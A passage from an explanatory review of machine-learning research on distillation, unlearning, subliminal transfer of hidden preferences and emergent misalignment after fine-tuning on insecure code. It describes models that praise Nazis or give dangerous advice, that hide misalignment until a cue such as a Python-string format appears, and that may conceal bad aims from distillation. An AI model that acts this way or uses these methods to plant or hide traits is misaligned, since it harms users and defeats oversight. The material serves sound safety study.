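where p(y) is the teacher's probability for the token y, q(y) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Here is an example with three tokens and invented probabilities. The last two columns give the derivative of the loss for each of the student's scores, under distillation and under ordinary training on a text that continues with "cat".

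| Token | Teacher | Student | p log(p/q) | Distillation | Text says "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.045 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| fish | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.092 | +0.15 | +0.25 |

The loss is 0.099, and it reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training on the text lowers "dog" and "fish" equally, although the student overrates "fish" much more. If the same passage appeared many times, with continuations sampled from the teacher's probabilities, the average correction from text would match the correction from distillation. But most long passages appear only once, so the student can learn from a single distilled token what would take many repetitions of ordinary text.

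The KL divergence still gives little weight to improbable tokens. Distillation can partly compensate by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 4 turns the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 into about 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, so the less likely tokens count for more in the student's training.

### How closely students match their teachers

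Even with this signal, students often fail to match their teachers' outputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often student and teacher gave the same top answer on new images. With a small network and handwritten digits, they agreed more than 99% of the time. With a larger network and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even though student and teacher had the same architecture and the student trained on extra synthetic images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, agreement reached 86% at best.

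Copying did not cause all of that agreement. Students of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, because networks that classify most images correctly will agree on most images.

A perfect match was possible, since a student with the teacher's own weights would have achieved it. Students disagreed with their teachers even on the images they had trained on, so too little data was not the main obstacle. In one test, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues concluded that gradient descent was settling on poor solutions. They then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students still ended up far from a match when the teacher's share was 25% or less, but agreement jumped to nearly 100% when it was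 37.5%. Starting a student from the teacher's initial weights did not improve test agreement, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from unrelated random weights, although the student's internal activity was slightly more similar to the teacher's.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement between students and teachers always fell short of 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, in language models, how closely students agreed with their teachers correlated only weakly with how well they performed. A student may therefore perform as well as its teacher without sharing its outputs, so testing whether shared outputs lead to shared internals requires students whose outputs match their teachers'.

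### Matching a model that never learned Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) obtained such students with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a study of unlearning, the attempt to remove a skill from a model that already has it. They trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another model of the same design, called the oracle, on a billion tokens of English alone. A perfect unlearning method would make the reference model behave like the oracle.

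They then trained two students, one starting from the reference model and the other from random weights, to match the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text. Both students' KL divergence from the oracle approached zero. They repeated the experiment with models of 300 million parameters, where the skills to keep were addition and subtraction and the skills to lose were multiplication and division.

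Finally, they retrained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean in the reference model's original training data. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The student that started as a copy of the reference model regained Korean rapidly, while the student that started from random weights learned it slowly, at close to the oracle's pace. The result was the same for arithmetic, and the pattern held at every learning rate.

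The two-weight network, with h = w₁x and y = w₂h, shows how equal outputs can hide a difference like this. Suppose one version has w₁ = 3 and another has w₁ = 0.1, with w₂ = 0 in both. Both output 0 for every input. Suppose we then train both to output 3 when the input is 1, with a step size of 0.01. The derivative for w₂ is (0 − 3)·3 = −9 in the first version and (0 − 3)·0.1 = −0.3 in the second. After one step, their outputs are 0.27 and 0.0003. The first version already had a working hidden unit and only had to reconnect it. Bruce Lee, the lead author, gives much the same explanation in a personal account, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He argues that unlearning methods usually suppress a behaviour but leave the structure behind it in place, so later training can restore the behaviour most easily by reconnecting that structure.

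This is good evidence against the claim that gradient descent removes any machinery that doesn't improve performance. The machinery for Korean was active when matching began. It made the student's predictions on Korean text differ from the oracle's, and the loss corrected those predictions at every token and across the whole vocabulary. Even so, enough of the machinery survived for the skill to come back quickly. Once the outputs matched, the loss produced almost no gradient to remove what was left.

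A much longer run might have removed more, because weight decay shrinks idle weights. Even at the highest learning rate in the language experiment, an idle weight would take about 17,000 steps to halve, probably far longer than the run lasted. The arithmetic experiment used no weight decay. Some of the machinery behind the Korean skill probably also helps with English, which would protect it. A goal with no other use might be easier to remove.

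### How much has to go before the skill does

Lee and colleagues next replaced the oracle with a more realistic teacher, a model that had learned Korean and then gone through an ordinary unlearning method. One such method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary on Korean text. This raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about the loss of a uniform guess, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The teacher relearned Korean quickly, but a student that started from random weights and was trained to copy the teacher's outputs relearned it much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

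The student seems to learn more of a skill when it is poorly suppressed in the teacher. In arithmetic, the most successful suppression method left the teacher with 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division, and its student resisted relearning well. Another method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy, and its student resisted relearning less.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights without discarding them completely. They replaced the suppressed model's weights θ with

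θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the original to lose. They then distilled the undamaged model's outputs into the damaged one until it had recovered its performance on the skills they wanted to keep. More damage made the unwanted skill slower to return but took more training to repair. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while multiplication and division needed about 0.55.

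This gradual effect strengthens the explanation about inherited weights, since the objective stayed the same while the result changed with how much old structure was left for training to build on. The explanation is harder to test on a larger model. With Gemma 2 2B, an α of 0.25 reduced the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 0.55 to 0.49 after repair, and an α of 0.6 left it at 0.25, the score expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to undertraining, because they could distil on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

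### A preference carried by lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a teacher model appears to pass a hidden trait to a student model. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and a version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They then use the ordinary next-token loss to fine-tune a student on those lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. After training, it names owls when someone asks about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

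*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen 2.5. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Tang, Anand and Paulo also produced the effect by training all the weights with plain gradient descent (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026), so LoRA is not necessary.

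Tang and colleagues measured the effect in the open model Pythia-160M. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer a certain animal, had them write lists of numbers, filtered the lists and trained students on them under many settings. As controls, they trained other students on numbers from the same model without the preference. Of the students that shared the teacher's starting model, 97% gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. Among those, the median gain over the matched control was 35.3 percentage points. The preference showed up mainly on prompts that asked about preferences, so the training had not just made the animal's name more likely everywhere.

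### The theorem about one gradient step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain why a shared start would matter. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out its core. Suppose teacher and student both start with the weights θ₀, and a little training on the trait moves the teacher's weights by Δ. On some unrelated input, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by about

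δ = η JᵀJΔ.

The dot product of the two movements shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so under this approximation the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the unrelated input is. It has some component in the teacher's direction unless learning the trait left the teacher's outputs on that input unchanged. If the teacher's step was a gradient step on a loss for liking owls, a small enough step by the student also reduces that loss.

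Suppose a model has two trainable weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 1. Its score for a number is w₁ + w₂, and its score for owls is w₁. Training the teacher to favour owls raises w₁ to 1.2, which also raises the number score from 2 to 2.2. The student trains only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so gradient descent raises each to 1.1, and the student's number score reaches 2.2. Its owl score also rises from 1 to 1.1, without any training on owls.

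Another student might compute its owl score as 2 − w₁. It begins with the same two scores, 2 and 1, and the same training again raises both weights to 1.1, but its owl score falls to 0.9. Training on the same data can therefore push the outputs of two models in opposite directions, even if those outputs were equal at the start, if the models compute them differently.

The theorem applies near the shared starting point, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* notes that it doesn't guarantee later steps stay aligned. Moving the teacher further from that point gives the student a clearer signal at first, but J changes along the way, and many different weight changes can produce similar outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) extends the analysis to many steps. It finds that the noise in each step is much larger than the useful part but tends to cancel out, while a small drift towards the teacher's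 objective accumulates.

### Students with different starting weights

The theorem does not guarantee transfer to a student with different starting weights, but it doesn't rule it out. Tang and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights. According to the paper, the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers arises by accident in a particular network, so a student without the same accidental link cannot recover the preference from the numbers.

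Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what teacher and student had in common. Their results for Pythia, with students trained on lists of numbers, were:

| Shared by teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
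| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing starting weights greatly increases the effect in Pythia, but transfer without them was still well above chance. The medians exclude students that failed to beat every control, so typical gains in the lower rows were even smaller than the medians. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The contrast was milder in OLMo, another family of open models, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models that shared neither starting weights nor training corpus. Sharing only the corpus gave 3.4 points, more than the 2.1 from sharing only the starting weights.

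Part of the signal was fairly simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers nearly eliminated the effect in larger models trained as assistants, so the information may take different forms in different models.

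The denser signal made the starting weights matter less. In other experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's full probabilities at every token. In the comparison of starting weights, data order and corpus, every student preferred the animal more than its control did, and students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. Transfer also succeeded in 26 of 30 pairings of different models from a wider range of sizes and families.

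Much of that transfer had a visible source in the teacher's probabilities, which included one for "bear" at each position even though the researchers had screened the text for animals. When they restricted the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and also excluded 43 spellings of animal names, transfer dropped sharply. Some remained between copies of the same model, but almost none from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. A full set of probabilities can therefore teach a preference openly, through tokens that never appear in the text, and this route doesn't depend much on shared weights.

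### What the teacher's outputs contain and what the student already has

Training a student to match another model's outputs left a hidden skill in place in the Korean experiment but transferred a hidden preference in subliminal learning. In both, the loss specified how the outputs had to change, and the student's existing weights determined which internal changes would achieve that. The student that knew Korean could match the oracle by disconnecting some of its machinery, which left the rest in place. A student that starts from the same weights as the teacher can match the teacher's numbers by shifting its weights partly in the direction the teacher's moved, so it also picks up the preference.

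Whether a student learns a trait or skill also depends on how much it affects the teacher's outputs. A preference for owls shifts the teacher's probabilities for numbers, so it affects the number lists the teacher generates. A well-suppressed skill has almost no effect on the outputs, so a student that starts from random weights has almost nothing to learn it from.

Stanton and colleagues found that starting the student and teacher from the same weights made no difference. This is also consistent with the theorem, which only covers teachers that remain close to the shared starting weights. Their teachers had trained all the way from random weights and ended up far from where they started, whereas a teacher in a subliminal learning experiment has usually been given only an instruction or a short fine-tuning. When Stanton and colleagues started students close to the teacher's final weights,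 the students matched the teacher nearly perfectly.

A teacher's answers about its own preferences do not fully predict what it will pass on to a student. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference for an animal by fine-tuning them on documents that described it as people's favourite. Teachers trained with those statements at the start of each document had about the same measured preference as teachers trained with them at the end, but passed on substantially less of it to their students. The teachers' full output probabilities must have differed in ways that the test questions did not detect.

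Bruce Lee suggests distilling a model that behaves well but may be hiding bad aims. He argues that a student starting from random weights would learn what the teacher pretends to be, and that hidden traits would not transfer unless the two models started from the same weights. His team's results support this for skills that barely affect the outputs. The assumption is riskier for an aim that changes the teacher's probabilities even slightly, because Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting weights. Their students were already pretrained, though, which may matter a great deal. Students taken from step 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 acquired almost nothing from late teachers, but by step 4,000 students could acquire the preference. A student distilled from random weights would train well past that stage, learning from the teacher's probabilities throughout.

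## What fine-tuning on fixed outputs changes elsewhere

Subliminal learning showed that fine-tuning on lists of numbers can change which animal a model prefers. In many other experiments with the same design, researchers train a model on a narrow set of answers, test it on unrelated questions, and look inside it for a change that connects the two. The loss covers only the narrow answers, so it doesn't determine how the model behaves on other questions, just as the toy-language models' loss didn't determine how they would complete "abaa". Any consistent change in that behaviour depends on how the network already worked and how training altered it.

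### Insecure code and harmful answers

Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known case by accident and reported it in 2025. A version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users didn't ask for flaws and the answers didn't mention them. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

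The original experiments measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, including one about how to make a quick buck and one that offers to grant the model a wish. A second model scored each answer for coherence and alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it was reasonably coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the original rates at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1. The rate was only 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and they got 6.6% when they repeated that experiment.

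Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model, and neither became broadly misaligned. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but its users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The second control is more informative because the loss applied to the same target tokens and only the text before them differed. They suggested that a teacher's request explains the insecure code without any malicious intent by the assistant.

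The teaching context restricted the circumstances in which GPT-4.1 behaved badly, but did not fully prevent the effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) surrounded the eight questions with wording like that of the teaching requests. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

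Fine-tuning on harmless answers can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for bird species. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention.

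Another dataset from "Weird Generalization" combines 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Those 90 questions all ask for answers in an unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues report that when GPT-4.1 was trained on this data and then asked to use that format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. Without the format, it behaved normally. In this case and the bird case, the model seems to have learned what kind of speaker or period would make the training answers likely, although it only had to produce the answers to reduce the loss.

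### Features for bad characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal change. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer as the model processed pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning increased their activity on 44 test prompts.

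The researchers tested the top 1,000 features by adding each feature's vector to the original model's activations to see whether it would cause misaligned answers. They also subtracted each vector from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether their answers would improve. Ten features had the strongest effects in both directions. The strongest of these, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain. Several of the others represent sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

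Like the persona selection model, Wang and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment starts from the characters that a model learns to represent in pretraining. Some of these characters are reckless or cruel and would be likely to give bad advice about cars, so when the model is fine-tuned on bad car advice, strengthening their features lowers the loss. The same features influence answers on other subjects, so the model becomes worse in general. Wang and colleagues got the same effect with reinforcement learning, which provides a sparser signal. They take this as a sign that the broad change is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

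Two results count against the rival explanation that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training, which the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Drake and Eberstadt compared two directions in the activity of Qwen2.5-32B, one from the model before assistant training to the model after it, and the other from aligned answers to misaligned ones.

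Every model fine-tuned from the assistant version moved a long way back along the first direction (a cosine of −0.75 to −0.80, where −1 would mean straight back), including models trained on secure code, which did not become misaligned. Only the models trained with LoRA on insecure code moved towards misalignment along the second direction. This movement was a small part of the total change (a cosine of about 0.11), but it distinguished the misaligned models from the others.

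The feature account is incomplete even for GPT-4o. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts. Models fine-tuned on bad advice, however, often became less accurate. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of the ten features. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen several existing representations, in proportions that depend on the data.

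### Why the broad change can be easier to learn

Training on one subject can change a model's answers on every subject. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's score for harmful advice must rise by 6 on medical questions. The model has a feature for reckless speakers, with a value of 3 on all questions, and a feature for medical topics, with a value of 1 on medical questions and 0 on others. Neither feature affects the score yet. Raising the first feature's outgoing weight by 2 or the second's by 6 would produce the required increase, but changing the first would also raise the score by 6 on all other questions.

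Gradient descent changes both weights in proportion to the features' values, so it raises them by 1.8 and 0.6. The reckless-speaker feature then supplies 5.4 of the required 6. On questions about other subjects, where the medical feature is inactive, the score for harmful advice still rises by 5.4. The training data contained no other subjects, so the loss did not penalise this rise. If the loss also penalised any change in the answers to other questions, training would reverse the increase in the reckless-speaker feature's weight and raise the medical feature's weight further to make up the 6.

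Soligo, Turner and colleagues did something similar with real models. They added a KL divergence loss that kept a model close to its original behaviour outside the training subject, and the model learned the narrow behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. Compared with this narrow solution, the general one that ordinary fine-tuning reaches had a lower training loss, and noise harmed its performance less. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that, according to Soligo and colleagues, the general solution also has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. Like the feature with a value of 3, a direction that pretraining has already made influential would produce a large effect from a small change.

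A narrow solution that fits the training answers therefore exists. Ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't find it because of an inductive bias, which can change with the fine-tuning method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when training could change all the original weights.

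LoRA's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. As Drake and Eberstadt raised the rank from 1 to 64, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, while insecure code tended to become more common. They suggest that a low-rank change is too limited to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it relies on the model's existing representation of a bad character, while a higher-rank change can build the separate mechanism.

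This pattern depends on the data and the model. Training all the weights on bad medical advice made 22% of answers misaligned. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, training on insecure code caused little misalignment at any rank. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the broad change occurs when the training answers are close to the model's representation of a bad character, or when the method allows few alternatives. Their evidence comes from one family of models, and they ran some of the experiments only once.

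### The same answers after a different prompt

Tan and colleagues used the result of the teaching control to develop a method called inoculation prompting. They leave every training answer unchanged but add a short instruction to the prompt, telling the model to show the unwanted trait. After training, they test the model without the instruction.

In the simplest experiment by Tan and colleagues, all the training answers solve school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers then uses both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. If each training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never uses Spanish afterwards, although it often still uses capitals. An instruction about capitals suppresses capitals instead of Spanish. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made capitals less common, but Tan and colleagues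 did not find this side effect in Qwen2.5-7B.

They suggest that the instruction reduces the pressure to change the model by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The derivative of the loss with respect to that word's score, which measures this pressure, then shrinks in size from −0.99 to −0.10. The capitals are equally surprising with or without the instruction, so the pressure to learn them stays the same.

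The researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every prompt in the insecure-code training data. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its broad misalignment almost disappeared. The same instruction also reduced misalignment from training on unpopular tastes. In Drake and Eberstadt's version of the experiment, adding such an instruction, a technique called inoculation, reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero.

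The instruction's effect depends more on its meaning than on its presence. One effective prompt told the model that its code often contained subtle errors. A placebo with much of the same wording but no mention of errors did not reduce misalignment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that instructions work better when they bring out the trait more strongly before training, as the explanation based on surprise would predict.

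Tan and colleagues also tested this explanation with associations they had created. They taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts suppressed Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and they could not explain why.

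After inoculation, a prompt can still easily bring out the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs that differed only in seed, the model rarely or never called itself Hitler without the instruction. When the researchers put the instruction back, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the trait.

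*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back a suppressed behaviour more strongly if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompts produce. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

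Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation left less misalignment when the training answers came from the model itself. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, and inoculated it by including an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they repeated the instruction at test time, 11.6% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. A model gives its own answers higher probability, so training on them should change it less. But in a similar test with Qwen3-32B, using the model's own answers did not help.

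### Blocking a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also keeps the training answers fixed but intervenes on the model's internal activity. Researchers first find directions in that activity that represent an unwanted concept. During training, they remove the part of the activity that lies along those directions. If v is such a direction with a length of 1 and h is the activity, they replace h with

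h′ = h − (h·v)v.

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), this gives h′ = (0, 4). The later layers receive 0 whatever the first coordinate was, so changing that coordinate doesn't change the loss, and the derivative of the loss with respect to it is 0. Training has to fit the answers some other way. The researchers stop removing the direction when they test the model. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

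Drake and Eberstadt tried a related method, with a direction estimated from misaligned and aligned answers. Their results for Qwen2.5, all after training on the same insecure code, show how much the outcome can vary when the target answers don't:

| Training | Misaligned answers to the standard questions |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.75% |
| LoRA, with a random direction removed | 4.4% |
| LoRA, with the misalignment direction removed | 1.6% |
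| LoRA, with an inoculation prompt | 0.0% |
| All weights trained | 0.3% |

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one direction reduced misalignment while the model kept its narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which direction the researchers removed. Some misalignment remained, perhaps because one direction captures only part of the representation.

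Another intervention on the same kind of direction increased misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on bad medical advice and pushed the activity away from misalignment throughout training, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Pushing in random directions did not raise the rate.

An example suggests how this could happen. Suppose fitting the training answers requires a value of 5 along the misalignment direction, and the intervention subtracts 3 from what the weights produce. Training must then make the weights produce 8, and that 8 remains when the researchers stop subtracting at test time. Adding 3 during training would have the opposite effect, because the weights would need to produce only 2. Researchers have used persona vectors this way to prevent unwanted traits. If the intervention instead removes the coordinate altogether, changing its value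 does not improve the fit.

Drake and Eberstadt give a less mechanical explanation, in which the bad character is a shortcut the model can do without when learning insecure code, but part of a more widely distributed solution when learning bad medical advice. Their experiments do not clearly distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, a developer who has found the right direction can still increase misalignment by intervening on it in the wrong way.

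### Old abilities under a thin change

Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but much of the network may stay the same. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small transformers whose pretraining they controlled. One task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In the most revealing version, the networks counted a's in nearly all of their pretraining examples of this task and were then fine-tuned to count b's.

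In the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could count the b's correctly by continuing to count a's and adding 1. For a string with three a's and seven b's, this method gives 4 instead of 7. The fine-tuned networks did well only on strings that kept the one-letter difference. Removing just 5 to 15 units made them count a's again and made them worse at counting b's. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper.

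Language models trained on children's stories gave similar results. After one of these models was fine-tuned to avoid plot twists, 12% of its stories had a twist, about the same as for a model that had never seen stories with twists. When both were then trained to write twists, the figure after 30 steps was 56% for the first model and 31% for the second. However, larger training steps changed the counting network's computation more deeply, provided the data didn't allow the shortcut of adding 1.

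Later work on larger models has also found remnants, for example in the student that relearned Korean so quickly in Lee and colleagues' distillation experiment. For emergent misalignment, whether researchers find remnants depends on how closely they look. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that training on insecure code had made misaligned. After they trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice lowered the score nearly as much, but did less to stop the model from writing insecure code.

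Dubiński and colleagues trained similar GPT-4o models further on as many as 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, like the code they had trained on earlier, 0.41% of answers were misaligned. That was about ten times the rate without the cue, and the original model's rate was zero. The remaining misalignment is small, and a developer might reasonably call the repair a success.

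Mixing the two kinds of data from the start hid much more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the examples and ordinary conversations the rest, GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the cue about Python strings, the figure was 22.3%. The model had probably learned early on to behave badly only in some contexts, since it trained on both kinds of data together. As with a wrapper, ordinary tests miss the behaviour, but no later training is needed to hide it.

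Training on ordinary conversations can therefore quickly correct a bad character that affects ordinary answers, but it has less effect on behaviour that depends on a cue missing from those conversations. This is consistent with the earlier calculation about a dormant unit.

### Predicting where a change will spread

Researchers have since found regularities that partly predict these effects, which were not obvious in advance. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly, using only the model as it was before fine-tuning. They averaged its activity over the training prompts and measured how far its activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more malicious answers to prompts that were closer to the average. The rank correlation between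 distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

That figure probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer that gave the best result. In the bad-advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a malicious answer, also lay closer to the training data. This may help explain the result for those datasets, but not for insecure code, where distance and open-endedness were not strongly related.

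The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code, and rewrote insecure code as requests for advice. For the same content, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average as the advice and chat versions. This helps explain why bad advice usually has a stronger effect than insecure code, since the test questions resemble requests for advice.

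They also dispute the claim that a single direction represents misalignment. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. Controlling a model with a direction may therefore require finding a new one for each kind of training data.

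Li, Dai and colleagues also reject the persona explanation. When they made a model malicious by instructing it to play an evil character, distance from the training data no longer predicted its answers. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to an evil character for every question. It is weaker evidence against a version of the persona explanation in which the character's features are active to different degrees on different prompts. Dubiński and colleagues describe something like this, which they call conditional personas. This version would fit both the distance result and the interventions by Wang and colleagues.

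Other researchers have used the persona idea to make predictions. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default persona shared across contexts and more local ones for particular contexts. Training that alters the default persona should therefore affect behaviour in more contexts than training that alters a local one. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours in 15 contexts. In Qwen3-4B, the similarity between a context's persona and the default one correlated with how far the behaviour spread (absolute correlation 0.72). *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, in five models, the rate of a behaviour in the training domain often had a regular relationship to its rate elsewhere. When training changed only a few neighbouring layers, unsafe behaviour spread more if those layers were early in the network.

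These experiments are strong evidence that training outputs don't fully determine what a model learns. The same 6,000 insecure answers produced a misaligned model or an aligned one, depending on the prompt before them, how many weights could change, and which directions training could use. The changes elsewhere tend to follow representations the model already had, so they aren't arbitrary. The interventions also often work for reasons researchers can state in advance and check with placebos or random directions.

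The regularity is still limited. Once a dataset is known to cause misalignment, a measure of distance can indicate which prompts are at risk, but it is harder to predict that a dataset will cause misalignment in the first place. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad spread as an open question, with personas, the data's implied intent and the training process itself as competing explanations. Inoculation also requires some idea of which trait to suppress. The prompt about a malicious, evil assistant worked on the model trained to express unpopular tastes, but a developer reading answers about out-of-tune recorder solos would have had little reason to try it.

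## Comparing per-token training with training on a single reward

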